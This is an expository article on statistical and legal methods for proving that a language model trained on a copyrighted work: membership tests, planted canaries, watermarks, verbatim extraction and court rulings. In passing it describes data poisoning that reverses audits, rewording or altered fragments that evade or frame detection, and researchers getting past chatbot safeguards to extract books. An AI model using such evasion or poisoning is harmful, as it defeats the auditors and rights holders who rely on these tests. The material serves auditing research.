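The best evidence for dataset inference comes from the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Maini and colleagues tested 20 parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, by comparing texts from the training data with texts that the Pile's makers had set aside. With 1,000 texts, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts, often with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or less. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The researchers found no false positives when they compared two sets of unused texts.

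These results show that pooling can overcome the weak signal in any one text, and that the regression can handle the lack of a single score that works for every kind of writing. They don't solve the problem of publication. The Pile's makers had divided their texts at random, and all of them were already public, so publication could not favour either side. In a real dispute, the author has published her books but not her drafts. Pooling makes this problem worse because the formula applies to any difference between the two sets. If fan pages or better editing shift the average by 0.1 standard deviations, pooling 1,000 texts will produce a p-value of 0.01 for that difference too. The badly matched pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment produced false accusations in the same way.

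### Replies since 2025

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the texts it compares were divided at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and trained a small model further on 450 of them. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts the model had not seen. The test wrongly indicated use at all five sample sizes they tried, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The two groups were hard to tell apart from their text alone, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59. But each post had its own subject and vocabulary, and the researchers took several passages from each, so the passages were less varied than their number suggested. The researchers also warn that an author could deliberately supply mismatched drafts to produce a false accusation.

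They address this by generating the comparison texts. They cut the author's work into snippets of at most 64 tokens, train a language model on some of them, and have it write new endings for the rest. The real endings are the suspected training data, and the synthetic ones were certainly not used to train the suspect model. Since synthetic text differs slightly from human writing, they train two classifiers to tell the endings apart, one using only the text and the other also using the suspect model's membership scores. If the classifier with the scores does better, they conclude that the developer trained on the author's work.

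This version classified the blog posts correctly, with a p-value of 0.01 for the used posts and 0.13 for the unused ones. It also gave the right answer for 16 parts of the Pile at a cut-off of 0.05. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues had used would have produced four false accusations. Publication also remains a problem, because reviewers and fans quote an author's real endings and never the synthetic ones. A model trained only on their pages could still produce a signal.

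A single book may also be too short for this method. Zhao and colleagues set aside 2,000 snippets for the comparison and trained the generator on others, but a novel of 130,000 tokens yields only about 2,000 snippets in total. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested the method on Pythia models with 2,000 documents from each source, and it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 when the generator was trained on nearly all of the text from each source. The original method was right in 28 cases with the same 2,000-document samples because it had real unused texts to compare.

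The original method then failed on OLMo 2. Zarzecki and colleagues used it to compare the training questions of two public exams with the test questions. For both exams, it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model had been trained on the training questions, which AI2 had not used. The likely reason is that the training and test questions differ in style or difficulty, even though they seem a natural match. Across 25 models and three detection methods, 201 of the 335 results were correct, with inconclusive answers counted as failures. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

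Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, promise something closer to what a plaintiff needs: a list of works on which, on average, no more than a chosen share are wrong. They mention the film company Strike 3, which alleges that Meta infringed at least 2,396 of its films, with potential damages above $350 million. Their method ranks each candidate among *n* texts that the developer is known not to have used:

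p = (1 + number of unused texts with an equal or stronger score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 unused texts score at least as strongly as a candidate, the candidate's p-value is 5/1,000. A standard statistical correction then determines how many candidates can go on the list. With a target error rate of 5 percent, the method's actual rate was 4.94 percent for one Pythia model on WikiMIA.

But the proof assumes that the known unused texts come from the same distribution as the unused texts among the candidates. This holds on WikiMIA because all of its unused pages are equally recent. Liu and colleagues suggest that real users could rely on material from after the cutoff or on private documents, but these are the first and third of the failed substitutes. A plaintiff therefore could not show that the proof's assumption holds in her case, even though the proof itself is valid.

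Some newer methods address other limitations. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) and *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) work without the model's probabilities, which helps with closed models but doesn't provide the missing error rate. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026), Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues estimate what share of a collection a developer used, which can matter to a fair-use defence. Their estimates for one image generator were off by about 6 percentage points on average. They tested only image generators and left out the case that matters for a false accusation, where the developer used none of the collection.

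### When someone interferes with the data

All of these tests assume that nobody has altered the training data to distort their results. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and describes a copyright dispute between three parties. A prosecutor has a text and can query the model. The accused developer may have reworded the text before training on it. A judge, who cannot see the training data, must apply a fixed cut-off to the prosecutor's score.

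The researchers took text from five sources, including Wikipedia and arXiv, and trained copies of a model with 3 billion weights further on the original or on reworded versions with the same meaning. They then ran nine attacks using the original text. One was a control that never consults the model, so the averages below cover the other eight. The ranges show how the AUC varied between sources:

| Text used for training | Average of eight attacks | Best attack |
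|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Reworded | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Reworded more heavily | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 |

The models had still learned from the reworded text. Other AI systems rated their answers to questions on the material about as highly as those of models trained on the original. These figures come from a form of training that adjusts only a small number of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after the rewording. They did not test pretraining.

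Rewording causes a test to miss real use but doesn't make an innocent developer look guilty, so it is mainly a reason to distrust a negative result. It therefore weakens claims that data was excluded more than it weakens the novelist's case, although it may leave her with no evidence to present.

Poisoned data can make a test report that a developer used a work it never used, or miss a work it did use. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an honest developer that collects text from the web, where anyone can plant material. In one set of experiments, the AUC of the best test fell from 0.647 to 0.089, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The results of dataset inference were reversed, with the p-value for used texts rising from 0.007 to 0.999 and the p-value for unused texts falling from 0.952 to less than 0.001.

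Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that a more accurate test can be more vulnerable. When the manipulation works well, a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on poisoned data add up to almost zero, so a test that does well on clean data must do worse than guessing on poisoned data. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, with planted text designed for particular targets, and don't show how easily someone could do this to a commercial pretraining run. But a developer accused based on a membership score could suggest that someone had planted the evidence, and the score alone could not rule that out.

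### Membership tests as expert evidence

In American federal courts, a party that wants to present a membership test would need an expert witness. As Judge Bibas (2023) summarizes in *Memorandum Opinion*, the expert must be qualified, the method must be reliable, and the testimony must fit the case. The judge decides whether the testimony meets these requirements under the standard the Supreme Court set in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, the judge considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges apply these factors flexibly, and no single one is decisive.

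Membership inference does reasonably well on testing and peer review, since researchers have tried the methods on many open models and published the results, including the failures. The main difficulty is the error rate. An expert could report the rate measured on Pythia, but the developer's expert would ask why it should hold for this book and a different model trained on unknown data. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) describes a similar problem with commercial forensic software, where trade secrecy can keep a court from learning which data a vendor used to test its product. In a training-data dispute, the developer is the one keeping the data secret, so a plaintiff could argue that it should not benefit from the secrecy. That argument seems better suited to getting access to the data than to getting an unreliable test admitted.

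General acceptance is also lacking. Zhao and colleagues present their method as reliable enough for litigation, while Zhang, Das and colleagues consider the whole approach unsound and recommend relying on planted marks or verbatim copies instead. Ertan and colleagues argue that reliability under *Daubert* should include resistance to rewording, but this is their interpretation, and they say they are not proposing a legal standard.

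Whether a membership test is relevant evidence depends on the legal claim. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that membership tests cannot support a copyright claim against an image generator, because the plaintiff must show that the generator's output is substantially similar to her work, and a membership test only classifies the work as "used" or "not used". This objection is weaker if her claim is about the copy that the developer made for training, which would be identical to the original.

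No court appears to have ruled on whether a membership test is admissible. The closest case is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, about a company that trained a legal search tool on questions derived from Thomson Reuters's case summaries. Judge Bibas applied *Daubert* to the parties' experts in 2023 and again in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), but the disputed testimony covered matters such as damages and the similarity of texts. The court had the training material. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that the court compared 2,830 of the questions with the summaries and found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 summaries had been copied. The court also relied on a concession by Ross's expert. Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions and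 considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

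## Marks planted in data before publication

A data owner can obtain the error rate that ordinary membership scores lack by marking her text before she publishes it. Mapmakers and dictionary publishers have long added a fake street or word so that anyone who copied their work would copy the fake too. For training data, the mark is a *canary*, a randomly chosen string that the owner places in her text to test later whether a model learned it. Because she chose the string at random, she can calculate the test's false positive rate.

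### The rank test

Zhang, Das and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership scores as proof, describe a test that avoids the problem:

1. The owner writes down a set X of possible strings and picks one of them, *x*, uniformly at random.
2. She publishes *x* with her work and keeps the others private.
3. When a suspect model appears, she calculates its loss on every string in X and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.
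4. She concludes that the developer used her work if *x* is among the first *k*.

Suppose that the model never saw *x*. Its weights *W* then have nothing to do with her choice, and the ranking would be the same whichever string she had picked. If she counts ties against herself, at most *k* strings can hold the first *k* places, and each string in X had a chance of 1/|X| of being hers. Therefore

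Pr[rank(x) ≤ k | W] ≤ k/|X|

This is true for any weights at all, so it is also true on average over every model that the developer might have trained:

FPR ≤ k/|X|

A model may well have an unusually low loss on a few strings through an accident of training, but the bound already includes the chance that the owner drew one of them.

For example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to an article. There are 10⁹ possible numbers, so if the publisher sets *k* at 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000/10⁹, or one in a million. Establishing this rate doesn't require training a second model or looking at the developer's data.

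Calculating a billion losses would take a lot of computation, so the publisher can compare its number with a random sample of others and get a p-value from the formula that Liu and colleagues used for ordinary documents. They had to assume that the comparison texts were a fair match, but here the random draw guarantees it. The publisher would still need about a million comparisons to reach a p-value of one in a million. Many researchers use fewer and report a *Z-score*, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the planted string and the average loss on the alternatives. A Z-score of −4 corresponds to about one chance in 30,000 if the losses follow a normal distribution, which the rank test doesn't assume.

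### What the owner has to prove

The bound fails if the owner didn't choose the mark at random. If a publisher picks 123-456-789, for example, many models will predict it easily, whether or not they trained on the article.

The owner must also prove that she chose the string before the developer trained the model. Otherwise she could query the finished model, find the string with the lowest loss and claim to have planted it. She needs to fix the string, the set X and the scoring method in advance, for instance with a timestamped commitment, and she could ask a notary to make the draw. If she fixed only the string, she could later fill X with strings that any model would rank below hers. The verifier has to trust the record of these choices but doesn't need to see any of the developer's data.

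The chance of a false accusation depends on how many tests a publisher runs, including those that find nothing. A publisher that checks 1,000 canaries against each of ten models, with a false positive rate of one in a million per test, has up to a 1 percent chance of making at least one false accusation.

Finally, the string must not influence any other text that the model might have been trained on. The name "Harry Potter" fails this condition because many other pages repeat it. Other writers are unlikely to repeat a jumble of characters hidden in a web page's code, where only crawlers will find it. Another site may still copy the whole page, including the string. A positive result would then show that the developer trained on some copy of the article, but not that it took the copy from the publisher. And once the owner reveals the string in a public court filing, she can't rely on it for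 models trained later.

### Random strings and copyright traps

The rank test limits false accusations, but it detects real use only if the model has learned the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one random string to many documents in a collection and pretrained models with up to 410 million weights. Longer strings strengthened the signal, but marking more than about 200 documents helped little. Adding more training data weakened the signal in a model with 70 million weights but hardly changed it in the largest model.

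Wei and colleagues also found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Its training data included StackExchange posts containing *hashes*, random-looking strings that a standard program calculates from a file. Some hashes, such as the one for an empty file, appear in many posts. The researchers could reliably detect a hash once it occurred about 90 times. One long hash gave a Z-score of about −10 after only 12 occurrences, but two others that occurred many times within a single document gave weak results. An owner therefore does better to spread a mark over many documents.

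Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested invented passages instead of random characters. They worked with the team that was pretraining CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on 3 trillion tokens. Into each of several thousand public-domain books they inserted a different machine-written passage, between 1 and 1,000 times. They then compared these traps with similar passages that they had left out. The best of their three tests, which used another model as a reference, had these AUCs:

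| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

These figures are discouraging, especially since the model saw the data twice. Less predictable traps worked better, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the least predictable ones. The average book had about 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of the longest trap would double its length. That much repetition would be impractical in a printed novel, but an online publisher could hide traps across thousands of articles. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a common crawler collected it.

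The traps as tested also lack the rank test's guarantee, because an AUC measured on other traps does not bound the chance of a false positive for a particular owner's trap. The owner could get such a bound by generating many candidate passages, publishing one at random and keeping the rest private for comparison.

### Watermarks made by rewording

Owners who can't hide text in their work can mark the existing text instead. Wei and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers can't see the difference, but it changes how a program splits the words into tokens. These marks damage text that other software has to process. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi applied them to a set of trivia questions, and the score of Llama-3 8B, an open model, fell from 68.9 to 44.3 percent.

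In STAMP, a language model rewords each document several times. Each version has its own secret key, which divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words afresh at every position, and the rewording model is biased towards the green ones. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, she tests whether the public version is more predictable to the suspect model than the private versions are on average, pooling the differences across all her documents.

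Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by continuing the pretraining of a Pythia model with one billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens. The data included four sets of exam questions, each making up less than 0.001 percent of the total and appearing only once. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Dataset inference, using the private rewordings as the texts the model had not trained on, gave p-values of 0.30 or more. STAMP also detected 44 posts from a newsletter, with a p-value of 0.0024.

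Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication can't bias the comparison, because the private versions have the same meaning as the public one and any discussion of the work would make all of them more predictable. This argument is convincing for summaries and reviews but less so for quotations, which repeat the public wording. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, ran STAMP with many random keys on models that had not seen the data, and found that its false positive rate could exceed the stated level. STAMP uses a t-test, which treats each document as separate evidence. If documents share a key, a model that happens to assign higher probability to that key's words may do so in all of them.

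Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) use green words differently in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They feed the marked questions to the suspect model and count how often the word it predicts next is green for that key. Half should be green by chance. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001 when training on a set of questions had raised a model's score on that set by 5 percent. A developer could run this test itself and report only the p-value. This would keep its weights secret, but the verifier would have to trust the report.

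Rewording suits exam questions better than literature. Rastogi and colleagues asked scientists to judge machine rewordings of 40 abstracts the scientists had written, and the scientists wanted changes to 12 of the rewordings. Novelists would probably object to rewordings of their work more often.

### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, plant a false fact instead of a fixed string. In their main example, a language model writes many different passages about "Heritage Pie", a dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They draw each of these details at random from a list of plausible ones. To test a model, they compare its loss on the planted combination with its loss on 1,000 others, such as a Heritage Pie from France made with turkey.

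An auditor can also test for a planted fact by asking the model questions, without access to its output probabilities. Cui and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 passages about an invented pie. They then trained it to answer trivia questions. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted details in 76.5 percent of its answers. A random guess from a list of 50 options would be right about 2 percent of the time.

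The dose was very large, however, with the passages making up roughly 0.5 percent of the text in that stage. The same share of a trillion-token pretraining run would be 5 billion tokens, or nearly 40,000 novels. When the researchers pretrained a much smaller model from scratch on 100 million tokens, they needed about 256 passages for a statistically significant result. An invented fact also must not be repeated elsewhere. If a food blogger repeated the recipe, for example, the condition of independence would no longer hold.

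### Tests that need only the model's answers

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that also rewords the data with a secret key but looks for the mark in text that the suspect model writes. A model trained on marked text tends to use the key's words more often in its answers, mostly where several words would fit. TRACE therefore uses a second model to find the positions where the next word is least certain, and scores only those.

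The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on four marked question-and-answer datasets, repeating the data three times. The p-values ranged from 0.05 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷². Training one model further on a large unmarked dataset weakened the signal, but the p-value was still 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

Such tiny p-values shouldn't be taken literally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran 12 tests on models that had not trained on the marked data, and none had a p-value below 0.10. But five of the 12 p-values rounded to 1.00, when a well-calibrated test would usually produce none. The scores evidently vary more than the formula predicts, perhaps because words in the same answer aren't independent. The errors happened to favour the developer in these tests, but might not with another key.

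Huang and colleagues avoid this weakness by returning to the logic of the rank test. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random from a large list of candidates and have GPT-5 edit the dataset lightly so that the two words of each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model for 20,000 exam questions, and count which of all the candidate pairs appear together unusually often. If the model never saw the data, the secret pairs should be no more common among these than any other random selection. With *N* candidate pairs, *K* of them unusually frequent, and *d* secret pairs, of which *s* are unusually frequent, the p-value is

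p = Pr[Z ≥ s], where Z ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, d)

The hypergeometric distribution describes how many items of one kind turn up in a random draw. If 2,000 of 100,000 candidate pairs are unusually frequent, a random set of 250 would contain about five of them. If the secret set contains 15, the p-value is about 0.0002. The p-value is valid for any model, even if the generated questions resemble one another, because its validity depends only on the random draw of the pairs.

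Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on three sets of exam questions, again with three passes over the data. At a 5 percent false positive rate, their word-pair method detected the data in 58 of 60 runs, while TRACE detected it in 36. TRACE's p-values were far higher than in its own paper, so its strength evidently depends on the data. The word-pair method still worked on all four models when marked text made up only 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning data, but at 0.7 percent it worked only on the two larger ones. They did not test pretraining, where the share of marked text would usually be far smaller.

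In *SIGIL* ("Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data"), Weinberg (2026) tests five kinds of hidden canary in a simulator, without training or querying a language model. In all 36,000 trials, the simulator draws random numbers and shifts them upward by a chosen amount when the imaginary model was trained on the canary. Weinberg reports an AUC of 0.892 and calls the method suitable for court, but the results follow from the simulator's settings and are no evidence that the method works.

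### Removal, dilution and hidden probabilities

Most developers delete duplicate text, so they may remove repeated marks without looking for them. When Cui and colleagues ran a standard filter on a small dataset, it removed about half of the copies of a repeated 100-token passage. It missed random strings of ten characters because they were too short, though longer strings make better marks. The researchers then built a filter to find marks by looking for phrases that are both frequent and hard to predict. It caught the random strings and the repeated passages but not the varied descriptions of Heritage Pie. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly proposes replacing exact copies of traps with near-copies.

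A developer that rewords its training data would erase many marks based on wording. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method withstands deliberate rewriting. Since a developer can delete a mark and keep the work, failing to detect the mark is poor evidence that the developer left the work out of its training data.

The effect of dilution is harder to judge. A single copy of a mark usually leaves a faint trace, as single documents did in the OLMo 2 experiment. STAMP compensates by pooling hundreds of texts, but Rastogi and colleagues tested it on a few billion tokens, while commercial developers use trillions. Larger models memorize more, which should help, but nobody has measured how much this offsets dilution at that scale.

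Access is a further obstacle, because the tests that work on pretraining mostly need information that commercial APIs hide:

| Mark | Largest model tested | Stage of training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Wei and colleagues) | 410 million weights (176 billion for natural hashes) | Pretraining | Token probabilities |
| Copyright traps (Meeus and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | Pretraining | Token probabilities |
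| STAMP (Rastogi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Continued pretraining | Token probabilities |
| Green-word predictions (Sander and colleagues) | 1 billion | Pretraining | Next-token predictions |
| Invented facts (Cui and colleagues) | 7 billion | Continued pretraining | Text only |
| TRACE (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | 7 billion | Mostly fine-tuning | Text only |
| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 9 billion | Fine-tuning | Text only |

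None of these experiments detected a planted mark from text alone after a full pretraining run. A court could order the developer to provide the missing probabilities, which would reveal much less than disclosing the dataset.

These methods also cannot help with a work that is already public. The novelist could mark a new edition, but a developer that copied her book from a pirate site probably has the old one.

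## Verbatim reproduction as evidence of training

If a chatbot writes out three pages of the novelist's old edition word for word, she has evidence of training even without a planted mark. A model that had never been exposed to those pages would almost never produce them by chance.

### The probability of an exact copy

A language model writes one token at a time, so the chance that it recites a passage is the product of the chances of the individual tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give a model the first *a* tokens of a passage and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next *j* tokens:

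p = p_W(xₐ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₐ) · … · p_W(xₐ₊ⱼ | x₁, …, xₐ₊ⱼ₋₁)

The *extraction probability* of a sequence of *j* tokens is the probability that the model generates it verbatim. It equals e^(−j·L), where L is the model's average loss on those tokens, so anyone who can calculate the loss can find this probability without sampling any text.

Such products shrink quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, it will recite 50 tokens in about 0.5 percent of attempts and 100 tokens in about 0.003 percent. The probabilities are far lower on prose the model has never seen. With a loss of 2.5 per token, the chance of reciting 50 tokens is e^(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

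The same arithmetic shows why models can't reproduce most of their training data verbatim. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable. Over 50 tokens, that roughly triples the extraction probability, but three times 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ is still effectively zero. A model can reproduce a passage only if training raised its tokens' probabilities far more than that, often because the data contained many copies.

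The prompt matters too. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has shown nothing about its training data, and neither has one that repeats a string from the user's own message. Zhang, Das and colleagues express this as a rough bound:

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible outputs)

Suppose the novelist tries 1,000 prompts and her 50-token passage could plausibly have gone two ways at each token. That gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, plausible outputs, and a false positive rate of around one in a trillion. The bound assumes that all of these outputs are equally likely, which is never quite true, and nobody can count them exactly. But for a passage this long and unpredictable, even an error of a factor of a million would only raise the rate to around one in a million, which wouldn't help the developer much.

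### Books in open models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books shared through torrents. They chose half at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the other 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

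The share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted passage is its *coverage*. The table shows how coverage changes with stricter cut-offs for two books that were in the training data of all three models:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
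| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized nearly all of *1984*, and its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent at the 0.1 percent cut-off. Two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, reached only 3.9 and 5.8 percent on the same book. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent even with Llama 3.1 70B.

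These figures are for snippets, and each test gave the model the 50 tokens that came before the snippet. To test whether a model could reproduce a book without such prompts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings where it stopped. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

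The researchers also checked for false positives by running the same test with the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had stopped collecting data for Llama 3.1. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of the novels, no passage had an extraction probability above 10⁻¹⁵, which is at least a trillion times below the cut-off of 10⁻³. Newer books are a poor comparison for membership scores, but changes in literary style could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

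### Books in commercial chatbots

To test a closed model for verbatim reproduction, a tester has to get it to write the text. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried this with four commercial models from 2025 and reported the results in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book, and if the reply was close enough to the real continuation, they repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

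Extraction did not always succeed. The researchers chose the settings that recovered the most text from each model, so the amounts can't be used to fairly compare how much each company's model memorized. The first step accepted a loose approximation of the book's next words, which alone would be poor evidence of training. Only the long exact passages that may follow can support a claim that the book was in the training data.

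A judge needs little expertise to compare a passage reproduced by a model with the book, and the evidence discloses nothing about the rest of the dataset. But she has to trust the plaintiff's record of the prompts, including those that failed to reproduce the text, unless an expert can repeat the test on the same model.

### Where the words came from

An exact copy shows that the model was exposed to the words, but not where the developer got them. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They extracted text from four places in the book, including passages that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A plaintiff could mistake these matches for proof that Microsoft had trained the model on the book.

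A model can also learn a book's famous lines from other sources that quote them. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines quoted widely online. A novelist would therefore get better evidence by testing passages that nobody quotes, preferably many of them from throughout the book. If a model had memorized more than 90 percent of a book, reviews and fan pages could not explain it.

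Even then, she has shown only that the full text was somewhere in the data. The developer might have bought the book, downloaded it from a pirate library or collected it from a website where a fan had posted it. If the model reproduced a scanning error found in only one pirated file, that could identify the source. Otherwise, she would need the developer's records.

A model can also complete a passage word for word when that exact passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model could produce when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed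 about 40 percent of the passages.

The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these passages and found near-copies of every one, differing by a few characters or words. When they deleted all text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1 percent of the passages. Many of the passages it still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had independently composed a distinctive text.

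This result weakens developers' denials more than plaintiffs' accusations. A developer that searches its dataset for a novel's exact sentences and finds none may still have trained on a slightly different edition. The passages were also short, and many of the texts that models recite are not very distinctive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that the memorized passages included many software licences and other boilerplate.

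Liu and colleagues then showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no version contained two consecutive tokens of the original. After brief fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original text word for word. A dishonest developer could train on a work in this form and truthfully say that its dataset contains no copy. An outsider could also plant such fragments on the web to frame an honest developer, much as poisoned data can mislead a membership test. However, this experiment too covered only fine-tuning.

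### Why silence proves nothing

A model's failure to reproduce a book does not show that the book was excluded from its training data. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, was in the training data of the Llama and Pythia models, but none of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested could reproduce even 0.4 percent of it. If Meta had kept its data secret, this result would have been worthless as proof that it had not used the book. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent.

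The amount of text recovered also depends on prompt length. The researchers recovered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Commercial developers can also hide memorized text without removing it from the weights, either by training a chatbot to refuse such requests or by blocking copied text before the user sees it.

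The test is even weaker for safety claims, because a model can learn a laboratory procedure from paraphrases without being able to recite any of them.

### Recited text in court

The New York Times used recited text as evidence in its suit against OpenAI. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example involving an article about a Russian military intelligence unit that had offered bounties to militants in Afghanistan. The prompt is the article's first 21 words, and ChatGPT had memorized the next 25. A reporter could have continued that sentence in countless ways, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But other websites often quote the opening sentence of a major news story, so this example alone can't show that OpenAI copied it from the newspaper's site. The Times has also fought for access to the training data.

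On November 11, 2025, a German court largely ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, in its lawsuit against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. The reproduced text helped GEMA win. Simple queries make such evidence stronger because the user has not supplied the words.

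Song lyrics appear on many websites, so the chatbot's answers could hardly show where OpenAI had found them. GEMA didn't need to show the source, because the court treated the memorized lyrics as copies in the model. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court therefore refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its answers, and to pay damages.

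The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending when the same court ruled on another GEMA case on July 31, 2026. That case concerned six songs and the music generator Suno. According to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using at least one, "Forever Young", while developing its model. The court again ruled largely for GEMA, and that judgment was not final either.

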